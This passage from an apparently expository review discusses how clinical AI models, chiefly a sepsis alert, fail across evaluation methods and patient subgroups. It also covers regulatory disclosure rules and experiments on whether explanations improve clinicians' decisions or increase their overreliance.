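Even for one hospital, the reported performance depends on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston that had not retrained it. They analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways, using a score of 25 as the alert threshold.

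The usual method keeps one score per stay. For patients who develop sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay. This ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis set off days earlier. It also favors the model because patients without sepsis had a median stay of under five hours, which left little time for false alerts. The other method checks at each hour whether the highest score of the past two hours correctly predicted sepsis within the next eight.

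| | One score per stay | Every hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

Doctors and nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the second column is closer to what they experience. Many hospitals let staff mute the alert for some hours after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after every alert, the hourly AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and muting then hides the later, correct alert.

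The hourly figures depend on the choice of time windows, and retraining could improve them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a retrained copy at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area health system, and found an AUC of 0.84 for predicting sepsis within eight hours (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The two studies combined their predictions differently, so retraining may explain only part of the difference in their results.

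Dutta and colleagues also evaluated the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC per encounter was 0.89 for the definition used in training, 0.94 for the one US hospitals use in quality reporting, and 0.85 for the one designed for public health surveillance. A failure statement should therefore specify which definition its figures use. The model's scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

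### Results by subgroup

The simplest way to find where a model fails within a hospital is to measure its performance separately for different groups of patients. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency department patients have conditions ranging from sprained ankles to septic shock, so the model can easily rank them. Nearly all intensive care patients have abnormal measurements, which makes them harder to rank.

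At Tuttle and colleagues' hospitals, the model failed in opposite ways for young and old patients.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases caught | Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |

The same threshold misses two-thirds of sepsis cases in young adults and triggers alerts for a third of older patients without sepsis. The missed cases may be preventable, because the model ranks young patients well (AUC 0.87) and a lower threshold would catch more cases. The false alerts are harder to fix because the model ranks older patients less well (AUC 0.75), and any threshold that reduced false alerts in this group would miss more of its sepsis cases.

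Subgroup results need enough cases to show where a model fails. Dutta and colleagues' table includes 1,397 encounters that began in obstetrics, with just one sepsis case under each of two definitions. The AUC was 0.80 under one definition and 0.04 under the other. Neither figure is enough to conclude that the model fails for obstetric patients, and it would be more honest to state that there is almost no evidence for them. In Zamanzadeh and colleagues' study, the groups with somewhat worse or more variable results were also small, with 258 Asian patients and 67 patients aged 90 to 100.

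### Searching for groups nobody listed

Someone has to think of a subgroup before calculating its results, and hospital records may not identify the subgroup that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist then labelled which patients already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, so the model did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

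Automatic methods search for such groups without the labels. *Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that turns each image into a list of numbers, looks for clusters of similar images on which the model makes similar mistakes, and describes each cluster in words. In a test with 1,235 known groups, Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed most of the groups, an empty result from such a search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden failures.

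A shortcut test starts from a suspected cause. Examples are the planted green dots and the comparison of X-ray views in the DDxBasis study, and the colour shifts in DeGrave and colleagues' audit of skin classifiers. The failure statement has to describe that cause as something a user can see. "The model relies on treatment devices" is less useful to a doctor than "this model often misses a collapsed lung when there is no chest drain".

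### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

For patient records, a developer can train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Zamanzadeh and colleagues did this for the dialysis model with a program called Mealy. The method is as follows:

1. Run the first model on patients whose outcomes are known, and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
2. Train a decision tree to predict that mark from the patients' data. The tree splits the patients with a yes-or-no question about one input, then splits each group again.
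3. Follow the branch that contains the most errors, and read off its questions.

On the invented ward, 100 patients had a predicted risk of 60%, and 40 of them stayed well. If the tree can use the patients' diagnoses, it might first split them by whether they had a recent seizure. Of the 20 patients who had one, 18 stayed well, compared with 22 of the other 80. The tree needs the diagnoses to find this difference, so it requires more information than the three-term formula, which never used them.

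A high error rate in a group does not always mean the model is faulty for that group. If half the patients with a predicted risk of 50% deteriorate, the prediction is accurate, but a rule that treats them all as high-risk will be wrong half the time. An error tree may pick out such patients because their outcomes are hard to predict. The developer can check whether the model is at fault by comparing predicted and observed risk in the group. After a seizure, the predicted risk was 60% and the observed risk was 10%, which is a fault in the model.

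In the first version of the dialysis study (Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the error tree traced the most errors to the highest recorded average size of the patient's red blood cells, and the next most to a high level of vancomycin, an antibiotic. An ordinary attribution would not have given this warning, because in the published study the ten most important inputs were largely the same for correct and incorrect predictions, while the error tree identified different ones.

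A doctor can't do much with the statement "the model is often wrong when the red cells are large". The researchers suggest that changes in cell size might reflect a blood transfusion. If patients' records confirmed that, the statement could instead name a recent transfusion, which a doctor would recognise. The developer would also need to confirm the pattern in other patients, because a tree that tries hundreds of inputs will find some patterns by chance.

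The warning also comes from the first version of the model, and its error branch may not apply to the later one. In the second version of the study, the researchers cut the comparison group of patients who never had the therapy from 4,725 to 1,562, and the overall AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.848. Even 0.848 overstates how well the model would perform in practice, because the test included people from the comparison group, all of whom the researchers had labelled "do not treat". Among patients who did have the therapy, the AUC was 0.770 at UCLA and 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai. Doctors would consult the model about patients like these, so they should see these figures.

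### Monitoring after the model goes live

A model can start to fail after it has passed every test, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for almost six months and found no decline. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week. The two smallest hospitals in the system had about four a week between them, too few to detect anything but a very large decline. A small hospital would have to pool several months of cases or share results with other hospitals, and would learn of a problem later.

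Monitoring is also harder once clinicians can see the alerts. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires both organ damage and a doctor's orders for a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, so it may be counted as correct even if it was wrong. A correct alert could also lead to early treatment that prevents the organ damage, and then be counted as false.

Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the second version went live. This is reassuring, but the hospitals were already using the first version's alerts, which may have affected the earlier rates. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model with its scores hidden from clinicians. A hospital can do the same before launch and keep the results as a baseline.

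The table shows what a failure statement for the second version of the sepsis model might contain, based on these three studies. The figures come from different hospitals, only some of which had retrained the model, so a hospital would need to substitute its own figures.

| Condition | What happens | How a clinician would notice |
|---|---|---|
| First hour, no blood count | No reliable score; 10% to 30% of sepsis cases began in this gap | The blood count is missing from the record |
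| Intensive care | AUC 0.76, against 0.90 in the emergency department | The patient's location |
| Age under 34 | Misses about 65% of cases at a threshold of 25 | The patient's age |
| Age over 69 | Flags about a third of patients without sepsis at a threshold of 25 | The patient's age |
| Alerts muted for eight hours | Hourly AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.53 | The display shows that someone has muted the alert |
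| Threshold copied from another hospital | The score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 | Ask which patients the hospital used to set it |

### Teaching users where a model fails

A clinician may not read a table like this, or may not remember it when the alarm goes off. Some researchers have tried teaching people about a model's weaknesses before or while they use it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some participants saw short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

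*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses practice to teach people when to trust an AI. A program finds groups of cases in which people trust the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group in a sentence. Users then work through examples from each group and get feedback. This training raised accuracy by about 5% on a task of finding traffic lights in blurred photographs, but it did not clearly help with multiple-choice questions. Showing people advice about when to trust the AI, without the training, did not help.

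Neither study involved clinicians, so the size of any benefit in a hospital is unknown, but the results suggest that practice is worth trying alongside a written statement. In a short session on the ward, doctors could look at ten past alarms, three of them after seizures, say whether they would act on each, and then learn what happened to the patient. Doctors have to be able to recognise the failure, which may be why practice worked better with blurred photographs than with exam questions.

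### What regulators require developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to requiring a failure statement. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Many medical devices that use AI count as high-risk, as do systems for emergency patient triage.

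Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation doesn't have to be contrastive or counterfactual. The right covers the uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital needs to check which date applies to its system.

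Instructions help only if they are complete. A 2024 study by Fehr and colleagues, summarised in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026), found significant gaps in the documentation of medical AI products already certified for sale in Europe.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends that such software describe in plain language its intended patients, logic, underlying data and validation results, and that it point out missing or unusual inputs for the patient. A time-critical alarm, such as one for sepsis, generally falls outside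 the exemption because the clinician has too little time to review the reasons.

A separate US rule came closer to requiring failure statements for the risk scores built into hospital record systems, but the government has just repealed that part. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended patients, known risks and limits, validation and performance (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

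In December 2025 ONC proposed removing this "model card" requirement. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It cuts 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it eliminates the model cards. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

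A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract with a vendor. But Michigan could not have learned from even a complete model card that a score of 14 there corresponds to a score of 37 at Emory, because only a test on its own patients could show that. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic's customers can see the full details of the sepsis model's development, so a hospital that uses the model can at least compare its own results with the developer's.

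## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

The case for instructions for use, failure statements and explanations rests on the assumption that better-informed clinicians make better decisions, but researchers seldom test it. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI, almost 60% of which included no evaluation. Only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field. The studies that do involve clinicians measure very different things, so a finding that explanations "work" can mean different things in different studies.

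### Five things a study can measure

Suppose a hospital adds an explanation to the ward alarm and wants to know whether it helps.

| Measure | How researchers get it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ask clinicians which display they prefer | Whether the display describes the model, or changes what anyone does |
| Self-reported trust | Ask whether the explanation raised their trust | Whether the model deserves the trust |
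| Understanding | Ask whether they understood, or have them predict the model's output for another patient | Whether they would notice a wrong prediction |
| Decision accuracy | Compare their decisions with the correct ones | Whether gains on right predictions hide losses on wrong ones |
| Overreliance | Count how often they follow a wrong prediction | Whether they now reject right predictions too |

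Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, for example by treating a patient who has just had a seizure as though the 60% were accurate. An explanation can raise doctors' average accuracy while making overreliance worse. Suppose the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and doctors follow it 70% of the time without an explanation and 85% of the time with one, whether it is right or wrong. With the explanation, their correct decisions rise from 66 to 78 overall, but fall from an average of 3 to 1.5 in the ten cases where the model is wrong.

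Some researchers infer trust from behaviour because questionnaires are unreliable. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how much people relied on a model's output. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key inputs from the participants. However, more reliance helps only when the model is right.

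### Explanations that clinicians like

Clinicians can prefer an explanation that doesn't describe how the model made its prediction. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. The most popular, ranked first by 15 of them, was a short written list of reasons for and against the prediction. GPT-4 wrote the list from the patient's note and the predicted outcome, without access to how the model had reached that prediction. No clinician gave first place to the highlights taken from the model's internal weights, which often marked words such as "of" and "with". The researchers had screened the examples for obvious errors, so clinicians never saw GPT-4 give a plainly bad reason.

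The most direct comparison of attribution, counterfactual and rule-based explanations is *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 39 nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine at two US academic medical centres. The model, a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, used 55 inputs to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

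Each clinician worked through five patient cases. The researchers said that the model had flagged the patient as high-risk, showed a table of measurements over time, and asked for the five most important signs of risk, in order. They then showed the three explanations one at a time, in random order:

- The attribution scored each measurement's effect compared with a typical record from the training data.
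- The counterfactual came from CoMTE, which replaces some of the patient's measurements with another patient's until the prediction changes. Here, the predicted risk had to leave the top 5%.
- The rule listed conditions that were enough for the high-risk prediction. One example was a lactate above 1.4, a breathing rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and extra oxygen.

After each explanation, clinicians could revise their ranking. They also rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from −2 (disagree strongly) to 2 (agree strongly).

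| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raised my trust in the model's predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It raised my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

All the ratings are positive but below 1, which stood for "agree somewhat". Attribution scored highest on every measure. Its lead was statistically significant but small, at 0.17 of a point over counterfactuals for trust after adjusting for differences between participants and cases. When participants were asked about each type of explanation in general at the end, attribution still came first for trust and understanding, but the differences were no longer significant.

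Part of that lead may come from the study's design. The attribution display showed the five most influential inputs plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it contained 5.6 inputs on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other displays. Clinicians were also asked to rank inputs by importance, which is what an attribution does. A task such as deciding how close the patient was to the alert threshold might have favoured the counterfactual.

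Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number that included attributions. Thirty of the 39 preferred seeing only the most important inputs to seeing a full list. Physicians rated explanations as more important after the study than before it, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow protocols more closely, so explanations have less influence on what they do.

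The study could not detect overreliance, because every case was convincingly high-risk. The researchers took five patients from the top 5% of predicted risk and altered some measurements to make them look sicker. An expert clinician then confirmed that the cases were realistic and would appear high-risk. A clinician who believed everything the model produced would therefore have made no visible mistake. The 0.54 for trust could mean that clinicians had learned to trust a good model, or that they would trust any model that came with a well-presented chart. The changes in ranking are also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted how often clinicians changed their minds but did not judge whether the new rankings were better.

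This gap also affects some studies that measure accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance.

### Eight physicians and the collapse problem

Liedeker and colleagues tested explanations on the choice between an epileptic seizure, syncope and a psychogenic seizure, the same choice as for the invented collapse patient. Eight physicians from two German epilepsy centres read ten real cases. For each, they gave their own diagnosis, explained it in their own words, and then rated three explanations that the researchers built from a model's output. The attribution explanation listed two findings in favour of the diagnosis. The counterfactual explanation listed findings that would have led to each of the other two diagnoses,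 and the exclusion explanation listed findings that ruled those diagnoses out.

The physicians rated attribution best, and the difference was significant for plausibility and comprehensibility. Although they rated the program's contrastive explanations lower, they evidently use contrast when they explain cases to each other, since their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses. Most often they called the case typical of its diagnosis. Excluding the alternatives was the second most common pattern and listing symptoms the third, and many physicians combined these. One wrote that the history was typical and that nothing pointed to another diagnosis.

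The plausibility ratings are also biased in favor of the attributions. If the method's two most influential findings were not on a list that medical experts considered relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced them with less influential findings that were. They describe this replacement only for the attributions. It makes an explanation sound more sensible but less faithful to the model, and it would hide the model's reliance on a shortcut from the reader.

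Most of the physicians would not use a similar explanation with a colleague, partly because they could not tell how reliable it was. In interviews, they also objected that easy and difficult cases came with the same kinds of explanation. Some wanted more detail for less experienced doctors, while others worried about information overload.

The study provides no evidence on whether explanations improve decisions, because the physicians gave their diagnoses before they saw the explanations. They all chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, so an explanation could hardly have improved their accuracy in those cases.

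### The wider research is mostly about perceptions

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations with clinicians. The median study had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more. Clinicians' perceptions were positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

Clinicians can rate explanations favorably without making better decisions. One of the 20 positive studies, by Chanda and colleagues (2024), tested heat maps for melanoma diagnosis with 116 clinicians. The maps increased their confidence and trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In a study by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), which the survey counts as neutral, clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse. If ratings and performance can move in opposite directions, the absence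 of negative ratings is weak evidence that explanations do no harm.

The same caution applies to counterfactuals' good ratings. According to Gambetti and colleagues, 12 radiology residents understood a chest X-ray classifier significantly better with counterfactual images than with saliency maps. In another study, practitioners who monitor diabetes risk found counterfactuals more actionable than SHAP charts. This is a strength only if the suggested changes would help the patient.

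A larger experiment randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two other kinds of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates it among the most rigorous in its field. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

### Accurate and biased models

The best-known experiment with both good and bad predictions is by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that they read two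 cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The maps for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as bones that had lost density with age.

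| | No explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 73% | 73% |
| With the accurate model | 76% (+2.9 points) | 77% (+4.4 points) |
| With a biased model | 62% (−11.3 points) | 64% (−9.1 points) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the accurate model raised it. Without explanations, they did so mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have. The researchers had expected the heat maps to help clinicians notice when a model relied on the wrong part of the image and ignore its prediction, but the heat maps barely reduced the harm.

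The heat map left too much for the clinician to work out. A doctor cannot tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model predicts pneumonia for almost every patient over 80. A failure statement could describe this pattern, and a counterfactual could show that the same record with an age of 75 would have received a low probability. Either might have worked better, but the experiment tested neither. It was also an online survey, so it could not reproduce the pressure of a real ward or the extra information available there.

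Even when the model is good, an explanation may add little to the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last gain was not statistically significant. The three conditions came one after another, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute the whole six-point gain to the explanation, although 5.2 points of it appeared with the prediction alone.

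### Do counterfactuals make clinicians more careful?

A counterfactual might reduce overreliance by making people think about what would have led to a different answer. Lee and Chew, in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested this with seven therapists and ten lay people. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and judged the quality of the movement. They first judged each video without the model, then saw its score and an explanation and could change their answer.

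Everyone used two versions of the system. One showed the three most important features of the movement, and the other added counterfactuals, such as how much smaller the elbow's range would have to be for a lower score. In each version, the model was wrong on five of the eight judgements.

Therapists and lay people both performed worse with wrong advice than they had alone. Lee and Chew measured performance with the F1 score, which here runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. With feature explanations, wrong advice lowered therapists' scores by 8.6 points and lay people's by 18.0. With counterfactuals added, the drops were 2.8 and 14.0 points.

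However, participants also rejected more of the correct advice. The table shows the number of decisions of each kind, based on the three correct and five incorrect outputs that every participant saw in each version.

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 11 fewer of 35 decisions (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Followed right advice | 6 fewer of 21 decisions (−29 points) | 4 fewer of 30 (−13 points) |

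Lay people became better at telling good advice from bad, but therapists became more sceptical of both by almost the same amount. The therapists made slightly better decisions overall only because most of the advice was wrong. If the model had been right 80% of the time, the same changes would have led therapists to make about 17 fewer correct decisions in every 100 (0.2 × 31 − 0.8 × 29), while lay people would have made about as many as before.

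These figures rest on few decisions, and six therapist answers could easily be due to chance. The F1 scores are also more favorable to the counterfactuals, since therapists who saw correct advice with counterfactuals did somewhat better than they had alone. But the calculation shows why a study has to report correct and incorrect advice separately, and why its mix of cases matters.

The mix also affects how to read the trust ratings. Participants rated their trust in the system at 74 out of 100 with feature explanations and 45 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower rating more accurate because the system was right on only 37.5% of the cases in the experiment. But on patients it had not trained on, the model's average F1 scores for the two things it assessed were 93 and 79, so 74 would be the more accurate rating for a therapist using it in a clinic.

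Therapists also took longer with counterfactuals, at 70 seconds per judgement instead of 49. The extra time matters little in a rehabilitation clinic but could matter a great deal during an emergency. Participants found the version without counterfactuals more useful and less frustrating, although their overall preferences split evenly.

One way to avoid blanket scepticism is to challenge people only when they trust the system too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave users counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's answer, only when they rated their trust above 8 out of 10. This reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate in almost all of its tests. A ward could not realistically ask clinicians for a trust rating before every alarm, but it could reserve the challenge for patients who meet a known failure condition.

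### Should validation replace explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of single predictions cannot do what people want from them. A post-hoc explanation approximates the model, and the approximation may be inaccurate for a given patient. Even when a heat map is accurate, the doctor has to guess which features of the highlighted area the model used, and tends to assume they were the ones a doctor would have used.

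Ghassemi and colleagues instead propose thorough validation, meaning tests of the model on many patients, including patients from other hospitals. They compare this with paracetamol, which doctors use confidently because many trials have shown it is safe and effective, even though scientists still disagree about how it works. They would keep explanations for developers, who can use them across many cases to find faults.

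Several findings cast doubt on the value of post-hoc explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did almost nothing to protect clinicians from a biased model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) lists instability, inconsistency, limited faithfulness and too little clinical testing as weaknesses of post-hoc methods, and warns that they can add to the uncertainty they are meant to remove. Some clinicians seem to care more about accuracy than explanations. Rahman and colleagues showed intensive care staff two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same alert, and the disagreement did not greatly worry the staff as long as the alert was accurate. For one patient, none of the reasons from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alert.

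The main reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that validation measures how well a model performs across a group, which may not tell a doctor whether its prediction is right for a particular patient. The ward model was perfectly calibrated across 800 patients but badly wrong about those who had just had a seizure. Ghassemi and colleagues could rightly answer that the hospital should have validated it on seizure patients, but someone has to suspect a problem in a group before testing for it. A doctor who knows about the seizure and sees that lactate and breathing rate produced the 60% estimate can discount it without waiting for a study.

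Explanations may also serve purposes other than accuracy. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct the factors crucial to an output, so they can judge the conclusion and discuss it with the patient. It adds that this affects doctors' legal liability and so their behaviour, but accepts that all existing methods are somewhat unsatisfactory.

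A third reply is that overreliance is not inevitable. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and shows that explanations reduce overreliance in some situations. If people do choose this way, they will often not check an explanation when checking it takes effort. Checking the notes for a seizure in the past few hours takes a few seconds, whereas interpreting a heat map takes skill and still may not settle the question.

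Ghassemi and colleagues are right that a hospital should first find out how often its alarm is wrong, since a chart of the reasons for an alarm is of little use without that. Their argument is weaker as a case against showing anything about the individual patient, because validation results help at the bedside only if the display connects them to that patient, as a failure statement does. Amann and colleagues describe the view that clinicians care more about getting reliable information from a trustworthy source than about how it was produced. A short reliability statement may be all such clinicians need, which an experiment could test.

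### A test for the ward alarm

Parts of a good design already exist. A study by Naiseh and colleagues (2023), summarised by King's College London, compared four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals, with no explanation, and used both correct and incorrect recommendations. Its main outcome was trust, whereas the UCSF trial of prediction intervals, which also mixes accurate and misleading predictions, measures decisions. A test of the ward alarm could combine these features and randomly assign clinicians to five groups.

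| What the group sees | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The patient's notes only | How well clinicians decide without AI |
| Notes and predicted risk | What the prediction adds, or damages |
| Notes, risk and a reliability statement | Whether validation results are enough |
| Notes, risk and a contrastive explanation | Whether reasons help without reliability information |
| Notes, risk, reliability statement and explanation | Whether reasons add anything to reliability information |

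The reliability statement would show whether the range of predictions crosses the alert threshold and whether the patient meets a known failure condition. The explanation would compare the patient with yesterday's record or with the threshold. Using separate groups avoids the problem in the neurosurgeons' study, where each participant saw the explanation last.

Another group could receive faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used them in ten cases where an AI suggested an insulin dose. The researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions so that the explanations no longer made sense, had experts check the result, and did not tell the clinicians. If real explanations help no more than shuffled ones, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

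When choosing test cases, researchers have to decide what counts as a wrong prediction. A patient with a predicted risk of 60% who stays well does not prove the model wrong, so it is safer to use a group whose risk the model is known to misjudge, such as patients who have just had a seizure. The cases should also include patients whose predicted risk is too low. Suppose the hospital finds that sedated patients often deteriorate at a predicted risk of 15%, because the sedative slows their breathing. A study in which every patient looks high-risk, like Brown and colleagues', could not show whether an explanation helps a doctor catch that mistake.

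If half the predictions are wrong, clinicians may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward. Each clinician could instead read 20 cases in random order, five of them with wrong predictions.

**Choosing the outcome.** The main outcome should be a decision, such as whether to see this patient now, scored against an answer fixed in advance. Ratings of trust and liking, and the time taken, can be secondary measures. Researchers should report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, then combine the two figures using the error rate found in practice. On the invented ward, 20 of every 100 patients at 60% had just had a seizure, so accuracy on right predictions would have a weight of 80% and accuracy on wrong ones 20%.

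Measuring overreliance also requires the group that sees only the notes, because some clinicians would respond too urgently even without the prediction. Suppose 55% of clinicians who see the prediction hurry to a seizure patient who doesn't need urgent attention, and 30% of those who see only the notes do the same. The prediction then accounts for 25 of the 55 percentage points. A good explanation should reduce that 25 without making clinicians slower to respond to patients who do need urgent attention.

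**Recruiting enough clinicians.** Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy on wrong predictions from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, a study needs about 360 decisions on wrong predictions in each group. If each clinician makes five of these decisions, that is 72 clinicians per group, or 360 clinicians across the five groups. The study would need somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. This is feasible, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457, but the median study in Gambetti and colleagues' survey had only 16.

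Written cases can't show how clinicians would use a display at night with several alarms sounding. If one display does best in these cases, the hospital could randomly assign wards to use it or a display of the risk alone, then measure how long deteriorating patients wait for a doctor and how many unneeded visits staff make.
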